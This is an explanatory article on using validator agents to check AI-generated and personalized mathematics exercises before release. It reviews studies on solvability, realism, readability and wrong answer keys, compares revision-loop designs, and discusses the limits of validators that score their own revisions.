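# Checking AI-generated exercises before release: validator agents for correctness, realism and readability

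## What generated exercises get wrong and what a validator agent does

A large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce new text, can write a school exercise in seconds. Teachers and learning platforms use these models for practice problems, quizzes and feedback. They also use them for **personalization**, which means rewriting an exercise around a student's interest while keeping its mathematics, such as turning a problem about pizza into one about basketball. Some of the results are faulty. A problem may have no answer, the system may hold the wrong answer, or the story may be unrealistic. *A Multi-Agent Approach to Validate and Refine LLM-Generated Personalized Math Problems* (Ikram, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bottle of water that costs $100.

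A validator agent is a second model that reads each exercise before any student does, judges one quality of it, and passes or rejects it. The hard parts are defining what counts as a fault and measuring how often the validator notices one.

### The parts of an exercise

An **exercise** is a practice or test question and everything released with it: the text, the numbers, the answer key, any answer options, the worked solution and the feedback. Each part can be wrong while the others are fine, and the harm depends on which part is wrong.

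If the text or the numbers in an exercise contradict each other, the student cannot finish it and cannot tell whether the problem or her own understanding is at fault. The **answer key** is the answer that the system stores as correct and grades against. When it is wrong, the system marks a student who solved the problem correctly as wrong, and marks a student who made the matching mistake as right. If the platform chooses the next exercise based on past answers, it then sends the student who understood back to practise what she already knows.

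Multiple-choice exercises include **distractors**, wrong options that should each ideally be the result of a common mistake. For example, a student who forgets to halve when finding a triangle's area should see her result among the options. If the distractors are absurd, students can find the right option without the skill, and the teacher can't tell from their answers who has it. If two options are right, or none is, students can lose marks despite solving the problem correctly.

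Errors in worked solutions and feedback can do more direct harm, because students learn from them. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined feedback that a language model wrote on statistics exams and found errors in about 7 percent of the messages. They ranged from a single wrong word to rejecting a correct answer to explaining statistical concepts incorrectly. In 30 messages the model misread the scale of a variable in a regression, a method for estimating how one quantity changes with another. Students who have just got something wrong are the least able to spot such errors.

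### Kinds of fault

**Solvability** means that an exercise has enough consistent information and exactly one right answer. *Elementary Math Word Problem Generation using Large Language Models* (Ariyarathne, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) quotes a generated problem in which Levi is painting a picture 5 feet long with a brush 8 inches long, and the student has to say how many more brushes Levi will need. Nothing in the problem connects the two lengths to a number of brushes, so it has no answer. An ambiguous problem has more than one. For example, the answer to "Two friends buy tickets for $12 and popcorn for $5. How much do they spend?" is $17 if the $12 covers both tickets and $29 if it is the price of each.

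A good question can have a wrong answer key. For example, a question might ask for the sale price of a $40 jacket at 25 percent off, while the key lists $10, which is the discount. Anyone who reads only the question will miss the error.

**Realism** means that the quantities, units and events could plausibly occur in the setting. In *Mathematics Teachers' Interactions with a Multi-Agent System for Personalized Problem Generation* (Walkington, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2026), eight seventh-grade teachers personalized problems for their classes, and one had to tell the model that nobody eats 7.5 boxes of mac and cheese. It is uncertain how much such numbers hurt learning. Walkington and colleagues think they stop students from drawing on what they already know and make mathematics look like something that need not make sense, but they know of no clear experiment that isolates the effect.

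**Authenticity** is a separate requirement that the setting be age-appropriate and match how students meet the topic in their own lives. "No kids play that anymore," one student in the same study wrote. Another objected that walking around a circular area had never made them think about its circumference. Such problems can have correct numbers and still seem contrived to a twelve-year-old.

**Readability** means that vocabulary and sentence structure suit the intended grade. A child who can add may still fail a third-grade addition problem that opens with a curator procuring fourteen specimens for a municipal aquarium, because the words are too hard.

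The last kind of fault is the easiest to overlook, because an exercise can be solvable, realistic and readable and still have the class practise the wrong skill. A teacher using Walkington and colleagues' system started from a problem about circles and got back a generic proportion problem with no circles in it. The teacher then asked the system to "please make it about circles".

Ariyarathne and colleagues offer the most detailed list of such faults. They built MathWiz, a system that writes word problems for grades 1 to 6 given only the grade, question type and number of problems. They took eight error types from earlier research, added four of their own, and asked two mathematics teachers to rate the severity of each from 1 to 5. The table lists eleven of the twelve types, with the share of problems from the finished system that had each fault.

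| Error type | Example | Severity | Share of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial problem | There are 50 balls; what is the total number of balls? | 3 | 5.4% |
| Unsafe topic | Adding up a murderer's victims over two months | 3 | 0% |
| Unsolvable | Tommy has 5 apples and a friend gives him "more" | 2 | 15.8% |
| Wrong for the grade | Adding $12.50 and $8.75 in grade 1 | 2 | 25.5% |
| Wrong question type | A subtraction problem in an addition set | 2 | 21.2% |
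| Incomplete sentence | "She 4 more apples from the tree" | 2 | 3.9% |
| Unrealistic answer | Amy has 8 candies and eats 10 | 1 | 5.0% |
| Inconsistent unit | 20 miles by bicycle and 2 kilograms on foot | 1 | 1.2% |
| Confused reference | A problem about two people asks the age of a third | 1 | 0.4% |
| Grammar | "14 mile" | 1 | 7.3% |
| Misspelling | "aplles" | 1 | 6.6% |

The remaining type, text that is not a word problem at all, turned up in fewer than one case in 200.

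The percentages come from a small, older model, a version of Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which the team trained further on its own problems. Newer models fail differently. When Ikram and colleagues used GPT-5.2, their validators rejected few of its first drafts as unsolvable, and the common failures were in realism and authenticity. The categories still apply better than the percentages do, but they are incomplete. MathWiz keeps only the problem statement, so they don't cover wrong answer keys. They also don't cover settings that students cannot relate to.

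The severity ratings are also open to doubt. Two teachers rated a trivial problem as more serious than an unsolvable one, but one could easily argue the reverse, since an unsolvable problem may persuade a child that she is bad at mathematics and a trivial one wastes only a minute. The ratings matter because Ariyarathne and colleagues use them as weights in a single quality score. The finished system scores 92.6 percent, although a quarter of its problems don't suit the grade they were meant for.

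### Generator, validator, refinement agent, release

The **generator** is the model that writes or rewrites the exercises. A **validator agent**, or validator, is a model, sometimes with tools such as a calculator, instructed to judge one quality of an exercise and return pass or fail with reasons. When an exercise fails, a **refinement agent** uses those reasons to rewrite it. Validators do all their work before **release**, when the exercise becomes available to students.

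Ikram and colleagues' system has four validators, for solvability, realism, readability and authenticity. In one example, the original problem gives the distance from the tip of a pizza slice to the crust as 7 inches and asks for the radius, diameter or circumference. The generator changes the setting to basketball and makes 7 inches the distance from the center dot of a court to the painted circle. The exercise fails because 7 inches would make the circle unrealistically small. The refinement agent changes inches to feet, keeping the number and the mathematics the same, and the new version passes.

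The circle on a real basketball court has a radius of 6 feet, and the same system included that figure in a revision plan for this problem. The exercise that passed is therefore plausible but slightly inaccurate. This probably does no harm in a lesson on circumference, though a student who plays basketball might notice.

A fixed rule, such as a spelling check or a check that every multiple-choice exercise has four options and one marked answer, takes little compute, gives the same result every time, and is easy to inspect when it goes wrong. But it covers only what its author thought of in advance. To reject the 7-inch circle by rule, somebody would have to write down the permitted size of a center circle, then the price of bottled water, and so on through every topic a student might care about. A validator draws on what the model learned in training, so nobody has to write the list, but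 its judgment can be wrong in ways that are hard to predict. The two methods can also be combined. Ikram and colleagues' readability validator relies on the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, a formula that estimates the school grade of a text from the length of its sentences and words.

A human reviewer knows things that neither method has access to. In Walkington and colleagues' study, four validators checked the problems and a refinement agent revised them up to five times before the teachers saw them, but the teachers still found things to change. They put in the names of their own students, replaced pop with hip-hop, and asked whether a player can buy a fraction of a block in Roblox, an online game. Some of these changes reflect taste, and others depend on knowledge of a particular class, which a validator could use only if someone supplied it. But a teacher who has to read every exercise closely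 loses much of the time that the generator saved, and a platform that writes a new exercise for each student on the spot has no teacher to review it.

A validator can accept faulty exercises or reject sound ones. Its **catch rate** is the share of faulty exercises it rejects, and its **false rejection rate** is the share of sound exercises it rejects. MathWiz uses Gemini, a general-purpose Google model, to check whether problems are solvable. Ariyarathne and colleagues checked its verdicts by hand on 200 problems and found a catch rate of 40 percent and a false rejection rate of about 12 percent. They reasonably accepted the false rejections, because a generator can always write another problem. The low catch rate is more serious, because every faulty problem the validator misses goes to a student. Catch rates also vary with the quality being checked, as does agreement with human judges,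 which Ikram and colleagues found to be better on realism than on authenticity.

### Faulty lessons at Alpha School

Alpha School, a network of private schools in the United States, leaves most academic teaching to software. Students spend about two hours each morning with an AI tutor. According to *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha's two-hour AI school day* (Arshad, 2026), the adults in the room, whom the company calls guides, do not plan lessons or grade homework. A faulty exercise can therefore reach students without a teacher checking it first.

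*Students Are Being Treated Like Guinea Pigs*, published in 2026 by the technology news site 404 Media, reported that Alpha's AI was generating faulty lessons. It drew on former employees and on internal company documents, which found that the lessons sometimes did "more harm than good". According to WBUR's radio item *Investigation finds faulty lesson plans and unhappy students* (2026), the reporter, Emanuel Maiberg, also found poorly constructed lesson plans and illogical multiple-choice questions. Alpha told WBUR that it "strongly disputes the inaccurate and misleading claims" in the coverage. Its statement defended the company's technology, privacy practices and approach to AI in general terms, but did not address any particular lesson.

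The documents carry some weight, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own product's faults in private. But the published accounts don't include the share of lessons that were faulty, so "sometimes" could mean one lesson in ten or one in a thousand. It is also unclear what checks, if any, the lessons had gone through.

The missing number matters more at scale. Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids* observed that software scales "and so do its mistakes". Arshad reports that by November 2026 more than 2,600 public school students in Texas and South Carolina were also using Alpha's platform. Anna Davlantes, an Alpha spokesperson, told the magazine that the company's learning scientists spend their days "poking holes in everything constantly".

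### Errors in exams that people write

Human authors make mistakes in exercises too, so it would be unfair to expect generated exercises to have none. One such mistake appeared on June 9, 2026, in the higher-level biology paper of Ireland's Leaving Certificate, the state examination at the end of secondary school. A diagram of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm and halves the number of chromosomes, labelled the four resulting cells "2n" (two sets of chromosomes) instead of "n" (one set). The error must have looked strangest to the students who knew meiosis best.

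*Leaving Cert* (Towey, 2026) reports that 36,946 candidates were entered for biology and that the mislabelling may have affected two parts of the question, worth up to 12 of the paper's 400 marks. Emma Ronan, a teacher in County Wexford, said that nobody had pointed out the mistake to students in her exam centre and that it "definitely impacted their performance in that question". The State Examinations Commission, which sets the papers, apologised. *SEC apologises for error in Leaving Cert biology* (Dunphy and Casey, 2026) reports that the commission said it had used no AI in developing the paper.

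The commission had made such errors before. In 2022 a mistake in the Irish-language version of a mathematics paper affected up to 2,000 candidates, and teachers said it left a question making "no sense", according to The Irish Times' *Exams commission acknowledges error in Irish version of LC maths paper* (2022). A 2010 accounting paper lacked a section and contained an unsolvable question. The commission said in The Irish Times' *State body apologises for errors in Leaving and Junior Certificate exams* that an error-free system will always be "an aspiration rather than a completely achievable goal".

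These high-stakes papers come from a public body with procedures for catching mistakes, and they still sometimes contain errors, but the exam system can correct for them. Thousands of students and their teachers saw the same diagram on the same afternoon, the commission acknowledged the error within hours, and the chief examiner could allow for it in the marking scheme. An exercise that a platform writes for one student may have no other reader, so if its key is wrong, the only person in a position to object is the child whose answer the system has just rejected.

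## The generate, validate and revise loop

When an exercise has only one reader, it has to be fully checked before release. This is usually done in a loop, with every revised draft going back to the validators. Ikram and colleagues built such a loop for personalized mathematics problems and tried three versions of the revision step on the same material.

### From the original problem to the final version

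The system takes an existing problem, a topic such as basketball, and a target reading level on the Flesch–Kincaid scale. Adapting an existing problem is easier than inventing one because the mathematics already works. The generator only has to keep it intact while changing the story.

Ikram and colleagues call their generator the conversion agent. They prompt it to write a version of the exercise that is realistic, authentic, as readable as the original and mathematically consistent with it. The validators later judge the same four qualities, so a draft that fails does so despite explicit instructions.

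The four validators check the draft independently. The solvability validator solves the exercise, compares the mathematics with the original and, if the exercise is multiple-choice, confirms that the right answer is among the options. The readability validator compares the text with the original and with the target level. The realism and authenticity validators judge the new story. The draft must pass all four checks, so one with a very realistic story still fails if its question has no answer.

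In outline:

```
draft = generate(problem, topic, reading_level)
repeat up to 3 times:
    verdicts = judge draft for solvability, realism, readability, authenticity
    if all four verdicts are "pass": stop
    draft = revise(draft, reasons from the failed verdicts)
return draft
```

The last line returns the draft even if it failed in all three rounds. In that case, no validator has checked the final revision, because each round runs the validators first and then revises. That does little harm in an experiment, but a platform would need to run the validators once more at the end and have a rule for exercises that keep failing. For personalized exercises, an easy rule is to give the student the original problem.

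### Three ways of using the feedback

A draft often fails on more than one quality, and the fixes can conflict. For example, adding a realistic detail makes a sentence longer and harder to read. Ikram and colleagues compared three ways of handling this.

In the first, called centralized refinement, the system combines the reasons from all the failed validators into one message, and a single refinement agent rewrites the draft to satisfy all of them. This lets one model weigh the demands against each other, but it also gives that model the hardest task.

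The second approach adds a planner between the validators and the refinement agent. The planner turns the pooled reasons into a ranked list of edits, with mathematical fixes ahead of wording changes, and the refinement agent makes the edits.

The third approach, decentralized refinement, gives each validator its own refinement agent. The draft goes through the solvability, realism, authenticity and readability validators in that order. If it fails a check, the refinement agent paired with that validator repairs only that fault before the text moves on. Each pair acts at most once per round. Refinement agents don't have to balance competing demands, but no agent is responsible for the whole text.

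Order matters in this sequential approach because each edit can undo an earlier one. Suppose a draft says that a player walks around the center circle, and the authenticity validator objects that nobody would care how far that is. Its partner adds that the coach makes the team jog a lap after every missed free throw, and that Maya wants to know how far she has run. The readability validator then fails the longer text, and its partner cuts it back to a player jogging around the center circle, which is easier to read but removes the reason to work out a circumference.

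Ikram and colleagues put correctness first because changes to the story or the style can introduce mathematical errors. That is also a reason against their order, because a solvability check that runs before a realism edit cannot catch errors the edit introduces. The next round's check can catch them, but no check follows the last round. A second solvability check at the end of each round would catch these errors too, and would add one model call per round.

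The approaches also differ in how many model calls they need. A pooled round takes five, four for the validators and one for the refinement agent. Planning adds a sixth, and a sequential round can take eight. Including the call that generates the first draft, three rounds take at most 16 calls with pooling, 19 with planning and 25 with the sequential approach. A first draft that passes every check takes five calls with any approach.

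### The 7-inch center circle

In the basketball problem, changing the center circle's radius from 7 inches to 7 feet keeps the number the same. The diameter is still 14 and the circumference still about 44, so the answer key needs only a new unit.

The planner had aimed for a radius of about 6 feet, the size of a real center circle. That changes the diameter to 12 feet and the circumference to about 37.7 feet, so someone also has to recalculate the answer key. The plan's third option was to keep the 7 inches and choose a smaller round object, such as the base of a trophy, which would leave the mathematics unchanged.

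The rest of the plan is weaker. One item calls for defining a variable "such as h = number of hours after noon", which has nothing to do with the size of a circle. It may be a leftover from an example in the planner's instructions. A refinement agent that followed the plan exactly would add the time of day to a geometry problem, so a planner can introduce new faults.

### The 600-problem experiment

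Ikram and colleagues tested all three approaches on 600 problems from ASSISTments, an online mathematics homework platform. They personalized each problem to one of 20 topics that students had named as interests, mostly from sports, entertainment and media. They used GPT-5.2 throughout, at temperature 0, which makes a model produce its most likely output each time. For comparison, they also counted the failures that the validators found in the first drafts.

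Solvability failures were already rare in those drafts and fell almost to zero after one round. Failures in authenticity and realism were more common, and they also dropped most in the first round.

No approach did best on every quality. The sequential approach reduced realism and readability failures fastest, reaching very low counts by the second round. It was slower on authenticity, where the planned approach had the fewest failures after one round. Ikram and colleagues suggest that a specialist can fix an unrealistic number or a long sentence without changing anything else, whereas authenticity depends on the whole setting. They also suspect that readability edits, which come last, undo some of the authenticity fixes.

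Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment does not distinguish between them. Running readability before authenticity would have tested the second one directly, but the experiment used only one order. A platform might still apply the result by first settling the setting with a model that sees all the feedback, then sending numbers and wording to specialists.

The failures also varied by topic and by curriculum unit. Authenticity failures were most common for classical music, Twitter and TikTok, while realism failures were most common for baseball, Mario Kart and the New York Knicks. Units on measuring circles and on proportional relationships produced many realism failures, probably because the story has to fit a given measurement. Readability suffered in units on expressions and equations, where turning a bare calculation into a story adds words.

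These rankings give the share of a topic's *failed* drafts that had a particular fault, so baseball's place on the list does not mean that baseball problems failed more often than others. The samples are also small, since 600 problems over 20 topics is about 30 per topic, and only some of those failed.

The large first-round gain matches other work on revision. *Reflection or Re-Generation* (2026) measured how much each of up to five revision passes improved a model's answers on a question-answering test. When a model revised its own answer, almost all the benefit came in the first pass. Adding a second model did not produce sustained gains either, although the two models made different errors on about 30 percent of the questions. The study recommends spending the computing time on fresh, independent attempts or on outside verification. Rewriting an exercise is a different task from answering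 a question, but the generator could similarly start again instead of going through a third round of edits.

### Scoring the revisions with the same validators

The main weakness of the experiment is that the validators whose feedback guided the revisions also counted the failures afterwards. A falling count therefore shows that the exercises became more acceptable to the validators. Whether they became better depends on how good the validators are. A simple calculation shows how much the improvement measured by the validators can differ from the real improvement.

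Suppose a validator checks 1,000 drafts, 200 of them faulty, with the same catch rate (40 percent) and false rejection rate (12 percent) as MathWiz's solvability check. It would reject 176 drafts, of which 80 are faulty and 96 are sound. If the refinement agent then repaired all 80 and damaged none of the 96, the share of faulty exercises would fall only from 20 percent to 12, because the validator passed the other 120 faulty drafts and they were never revised. The failure count would still drop from 176 to zero, which overstates the improvement.

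The number of rejected drafts can fall even when no draft improves. Suppose a refinement agent rewords 100 faulty drafts without ever repairing the fault, and the validator catches the fault four times in five, independently for each new wording. The validator then rejects 80 drafts in the first round, 64 in the second and about 51 in the third, because the loop stops at the first pass and never rechecks a faulty draft that got through. This example is extreme, since real verdicts on successive wordings are not independent and real refinement agents do repair things, as the change from inches to feet shows. But any loop that stops at the first pass has some of this effect.

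Revision can also add faults that the counts do not capture, as when the planned approach turned a product of two negative numbers into a purchase of Led Zeppelin stickers. Ikram and colleagues had three people judge 45 exercises, but all were first drafts, so the ratings help assess the validators' reliability rather than the quality of the revised versions. Some outside evidence comes from the classroom version of the system, which uses GPT-4o and gives the validators' pooled reasons to one refinement agent. Walkington and colleagues found that its validators flagged many realism problems during writing and that teachers and students noted few in the final versions.

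Another remedy is to have a person check the problems after the loop. The tutoring system in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates true/false, coding and debugging problems with GPT-4o, using lecture slides and past practice problems. If a problem fails validation, the error messages go to a different model, Claude, which revises the problem until it passes. A teaching assistant then checks each passing problem for clear language and fit with the course before it enters the problem bank. This works because many students share the bank, so each problem needs only one check.

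### One critic for everything

Using four validators is worth the extra model calls only if they work better than a single general one. Karbasi, Samadi and colleagues (2025) tried a general validator in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Framework For Math Problem Generation*. Their system writes middle school mathematics questions from scratch, given a skill, some sample questions and a difficulty level. Each sample comes with the percentage of real students who answered it correctly, which the team used to sort the samples into easy, medium and hard.

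In one design, a teacher model writes a question and its answer, a critic comments on clarity, relevance, difficulty and teaching value all at once, and the teacher model revises. The critic doesn't pass or fail the question, so the loop runs for a set number of rounds, from two to five. In the other design, a group of models takes turns proposing, revising or endorsing questions until a final model, called the CEO, picks one.

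Karbasi and colleagues then added a filter. Another model used Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks mental tasks from remembering to creating, to score how well the thinking each question requires fits the requested difficulty. The system kept the best matches, and the team also kept a random selection for comparison. GPT-4 graded the questions from 1 to 5 on five qualities. The table shows difficulty separately from the average of the other four, which are clarity, relevance, importance and answerability.

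| Method | Difficulty match | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Single model, no samples | 4.41 | 4.40 |
| Single model with samples | 4.02 | 4.52 |
| Group, random selection | 3.94 | 4.44 |
| Teacher and critic, random selection | 4.11 | 4.54 |
| Group, filtered | 4.96 | 4.57 |
| Teacher and critic, filtered | 4.88 | 4.58 |

Without the filter, the critic barely improved the scores. The average of the other four qualities went from 4.52 to 4.54, and difficulty match stayed below that of a single model with no samples. Difficulty match rose a lot after filtering, but this was almost guaranteed because the filter and the grader use nearly the same standard. The filter selects for recall in easy questions and evaluation or creation in hard ones, and GPT-4's grading instructions describe easy questions as factual recall and hard ones as advanced analysis. The team also did not filter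 the single model's questions, whose scores would probably have risen too.

Karbasi and colleagues call the improvements incremental and warn that they were all measured by automatic grading. Karbasi (2026), in *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence*, adds that scores rose from two rounds to three and then levelled off or fell, and that the group did best with three members and worse with four. Many grades were near the top of the scale, so GPT-4's grades barely separated good questions from very good ones. Small differences between the stronger methods may therefore mean little.

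Ikram and colleagues argue that a general critic gives feedback too vague to guide a revision. *RefineBench* (2025) supports part of that argument. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had a pass rate of 4.7 percent at first and 4.6 percent after four rounds of revising its own work without guidance. With guidance on what to fix, it reached 69.7 percent. When it revised its own work with the full list of criteria, its final pass rate was about 44 points higher than without the list. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, gained about as much. These models evidently found it harder to identify faults than to fix them.

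This strongly supports giving each validator an explicit standard and passing its reasons to the refinement agent. It is weaker support for using four separate models, since one critic with a good checklist might do as well. The test also supplied the right criteria, whereas a validator's reasons can be wrong, and a refinement agent that follows wrong reasons will spoil a sound exercise. Ikram and colleagues compared their three approaches with unrevised drafts but not with a single critic on the same 600 problems.

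### A pipeline that can return nothing

*EduAgentQG* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues against critic agents that give an overall score. A question that scores 10 out of 10 on four qualities and 2 on grade level averages 8.4, so it could be released to children who have not learned the material.

*From Objectives to Questions* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a critic returns a score and suggested changes, and a second module rewrites the question in light of all the earlier versions. The loop keeps a tree of versions, so it can return to an earlier one when a line of edits goes badly. It follows the branch with the highest value of Q + c·√(ln N / n), where Q is the reward expected from an edit, N is how often the search has visited the current version, n is how often it has tried the version that the edit leads to, and c sets the weight of the second term.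 The first term favors promising edits and the second favors rarely tried ones, so the search does not settle too early on one idea.

Jia and colleagues' EduAgentQG uses pass or fail verdicts instead of an overall score and divides the work among five roles. Its input is a learning objective, which specifies a grade, one or more mathematical concepts, a difficulty level and a competency such as reasoning or number sense.

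1. The Planner looks up curriculum standards, lists prerequisites and common misconceptions, and proposes several directions for a question, such as a real-life setting or a comparison of two numbers.
2. The Writer drafts one or more questions along those directions, each with its answer.
3. The Solver judges whether each question is clear, unambiguous and solvable.
4. The Educator judges grade, concept, difficulty and competency, using similar questions from a bank as reference points.
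5. The Writer revises any question that fails either judgment. As soon as at least one question passes both, the system picks the one with the highest combined ranking score.
6. The Checker verifies the answer and the wording of that question.

If no question passes after the permitted rewrites, the system throws the batch away and starts again with a new plan. If the restarts also run out, it returns a failure instead of an exercise. For a platform, this is better than returning the last draft, provided the platform has something else to give the student.

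The rule depends on correct verdicts, and one of the team's own worked examples contains a wrong one. The objective was a medium-difficulty question on repeating decimals for fifth grade. One draft asked for 2/11 as a decimal and offered both 0.1818... and 0.181818... as options, with only the first marked correct, although they are the same number. Another draft, about cutting a rope into three parts, had the same flaw with 0.333... and 0.3333.... The Solver passed both. The Educator failed the rope question, but for being too easy. It passed the 2/11 question, which then lost the final selection by three ranking points to two, to a sound question about whether 0.1666... or 0.167 is larger. With slightly different rankings, the 2/11 question would have been selected, and only the Checker could have caught the error before it reached a student.

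The evaluation of EduAgentQG is stronger than that of the other systems because the judges were not part of the loop. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 compared each generated question with one that a person had written for the same objective. With GPT-4o-mini as the writer, they preferred EduAgentQG's multiple-choice questions 32.2 percent of the time. Cheng and colleagues' method reached 28.3 percent and cost roughly 6 cents per question, against 1.4 cents for EduAgentQG. Removing the Solver and the Educator lowered the result more than removing any other component, and removing the rewriting step also lowered it.

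The choice of model mattered far more than the pipeline. Gemini 2.5 Flash, writing in a single pass with step-by-step reasoning and no validators, won 63.5 percent of its comparisons on multiple-choice questions. The full pipeline raised that to 71.1 percent, a gain of about eight points. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Gemini inside the pipeline raised the win rate by almost 39 points.

Jia and colleagues also had three mathematics education researchers rate final questions without knowing which method had produced them, a step the 600-problem experiment did not include. The raters gave EduAgentQG's questions 8.42 out of 10 for fit with the objective, and the other methods' questions between 7.97 and 8.24. By majority vote, they preferred EduAgentQG's questions to human-written ones 53 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for Cheng and colleagues' method and 39 percent for a single pass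 with step-by-step reasoning. The study sampled 100 cases, so each percentage has a margin of error of about ten points either way. EduAgentQG's lead over a single pass is probably real, but its lead over Cheng and colleagues' method could easily be due to chance.

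## Checking that the mathematics is correct

EduAgentQG's Solver missed that the options 0.1818... and 0.181818... are the same number. A model that judges a finished exercise by reading it can easily miss such faults. Mathematics allows a stricter test, because a second solver can work out the answer and a program can compare it with the answer key.

This invented exercise has a wrong answer key: "A headset costs $50. The store raises the price by 20 percent, then cuts the new price by 20 percent. What does the headset cost now?" The key lists $50, as if the two changes cancel out. The correct answer is $48, because the price rises to $60 and the cut then removes 20 percent of $60.

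### Solving without the key

In blind solving, the validator receives the exercise text and any answer options, but not the answer key, the worked solution or the feedback. It solves the exercise and gives its answer in a fixed format, and an ordinary program compares that answer with the key. If they differ, the exercise fails, and the validator passes on its working as the reason. In the headset example, the program compares $48 with $50 and rejects the exercise.

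Hiding the answer key from the validator matters because a wrong solution can sound convincing. For example, a quick reader might accept the false claim that a 20 percent rise followed by a 20 percent fall returns a quantity to its starting value. *MAGMA-Edu* (Wu, Li and Huang, 2025) describes a system for exercises with diagrams whose text validator does see the answer and judges whether it is right. With GPT-5 as the generator, the share of exercises with a correct answer was 81.2 percent without the system and 81.9 percent with it. With GPT-4o, a weaker model, the share rose from 67.2 to 83.8 percent. The experiment didn't include a validator that couldn't see the answer, so it doesn't prove that showing the answer is why the gain with GPT-5 was small.

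When comparing answers, the program has to treat 48, $48.00 and "48 dollars" as the same, and one half as equal to 0.5. In a multiple-choice exercise, the validator should judge every option separately. If it only picks the best one, it may choose 0.1818..., match the key and miss that another option is also right.

A mismatch between the solver's answer and the key means that at least one of them is wrong. Suppose 2 percent of keys are wrong and the solver also gets 2 percent of exercises wrong, independently of the keys. Among 1,000 exercises, the check flags nearly all of the 20 wrong keys, but it also flags about 20 correct exercises that the solver got wrong, so about half of the rejections are false alarms. If three independent solvers check each exercise and at least two must disagree with the key to reject it, the number of false alarms falls to about one.

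### Comparing several solutions

Real solvers are not fully independent, but their answers still carry information. The same exercise, again without its key, goes to several models or several times to one model with some randomness in its output. The pattern of answers suggests what is wrong:

| Solvers' answers | Key | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| All $48 | $48 | Sound exercise |
| All $48 | $50 | Wrong key |
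| Mostly $48, some $50 | $50 | Wrong key that matches a common mistake |
| Widely split | Any | Ambiguous text, missing information or a hard problem |

In the ticket problem, $12 could be the price of one ticket or of both, so some solvers would answer $17 and others $29. But if every solver reads the sentence the same way, they will agree and the ambiguity will go unnoticed. They can also agree on a wrong answer because they all made the same mistake.

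McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used agreement among models to check exams that people had written. They tested 15 models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 73 multiple-choice statistics questions from three exams. Before scoring the models, they took every question that at most one model had answered "correctly" and checked it by hand against the original exam.

Two keys were wrong, both in a 25-question multiple-choice high-school exam from the Arkansas Council of Teachers of Mathematics, dated 2011. For one question, the keyed answer was that neither type of inference was justified, but the right answer was population inference, which means generalizing from a sample to the population it came from. The other question asked for the names of three sampling methods in order, and its key swapped stratified sampling and simple random sampling.

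The answer keys were correct for the other questions that the models almost never got right. Some of these questions were hard, some depended on an image, and some needed a result from an earlier question that the models had not seen. It therefore makes sense to have a person review a question with a near-zero score rather than reject it automatically.

The individual models scored only 55 to 78 percent, so a solver need not be excellent to be useful in a group. However, the screen would miss a wrong key that two or more models also chose. That could easily happen with the headset exercise, whose key comes from a common mistake.

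### Filtering by one model's confidence

Measuring how strongly a single model prefers its answer takes less computation. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so a program can read off the probability of each option letter. *Generate-Then-Validate* (Wei, Stamper and Carvalho, 2026) describes a filter that does this with Phi-2, a small Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters. The questions were about environmental science, but the method also works for multiple-choice mathematics.

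Phi-2 wrote 200 questions for each of 41 learning objectives, 8,200 in all. Simple rules removed duplicates and questions with very short options or options such as "all of the above", leaving 6,043. Phi-2 then answered each question again, with the options shuffled and "none of the above" added. The filter kept a question only if Phi-2 gave one of the original options a probability above 90 percent, which left 3,426. Checking that each question matched its objective reduced the pool to 3,205.

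The filter rejects, for example, a question asking which factor contributes most to mangrove degradation. Phi-2 assigned probabilities of 28 percent to climate change, 24 to urbanization, 20 to overfishing, 15 to "none of the above" and 13 to pollution. Such an even spread suggests that several options are defensible. The filter's stated rule doesn't require the model's confident answer to match the stored answer key, so a platform that copies the rule should add that check.

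Seven middle-school science teachers then answered 64 of the surviving questions themselves. Phi-2's answer matched the majority of teachers on 58, and on one question the majority chose "none of the above". So about one in eleven still had a disputed answer, even though the confidence step had discarded 43 percent of the well-formed questions. The teachers may have been wrong on some of these, since the questions came from an advanced high-school course. On four of the six disputed questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answer as Phi-2.

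A stricter confidence threshold improves agreement but leaves fewer questions. Wei and colleagues compared Phi-2's answers with Gemini's using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance that is 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa rose from 0.67 without the confidence filter to 0.91 with a 95 percent threshold, while the pool shrank from 6,043 questions to about 2,856. The teachers judged only questions that passed, so the filter's false rejection rate is unknown. This matters less for a small model, which can easily write more questions, than it would for a teacher's own questions.

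### Turning the problem into a calculation

A model can translate the exercise into an equation or a few lines of code instead of reasoning in words. A computer then runs the translation to get a number to compare with the key. Some validators have a calculator and a code runner for this purpose. For the headset, the calculation is 50 × 1.20 × 0.80 = 48, which doesn't match the key, so the exercise fails.

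The computer does the arithmetic correctly but does not check whether it fits the story. A model that makes the common mistake will write 50 + 0.20 × 50 − 0.20 × 50, which runs without an error, gives 50 and confirms the wrong answer key. This method helps most with long calculations, where each step done by hand is another chance to slip, and least with short, tricky ones.

The order can also be reversed. In *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026), an arithmetic expression comes first, a program computes its value, and a model writes a story around it. The key cannot contain an arithmetic slip, so the remaining risk is a story that doesn't match the expression. Two checks look for that:

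1. A program compares the numbers in the story with the numbers in the expression, counting repeats. If the story adds, drops or duplicates a number, the program rejects it without calling a model.
2. A verifier model solves the story step by step, and a program compares its answer with the computed one.

The system records why each rejected problem failed, information that a refinement agent would need. The solving step has to catch stories that use the right numbers in the wrong way, such as adding where the expression subtracts, because the number check cannot.

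The number check is literal, so it would also reject good school problems. The headset story mentions 20 twice, while the expression contains 1.20 and 0.80. Words such as "half" or "twice" and deliberately irrelevant numbers cause the same problem. The check works better for personalization, where the program can compare the rewritten exercise with the original. It would accept changing the basketball circle from 7 inches to 7 feet but reject changing it to a realistic 6 feet, which is useful if nobody has recalculated the answer key.

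### Rules for one type of problem

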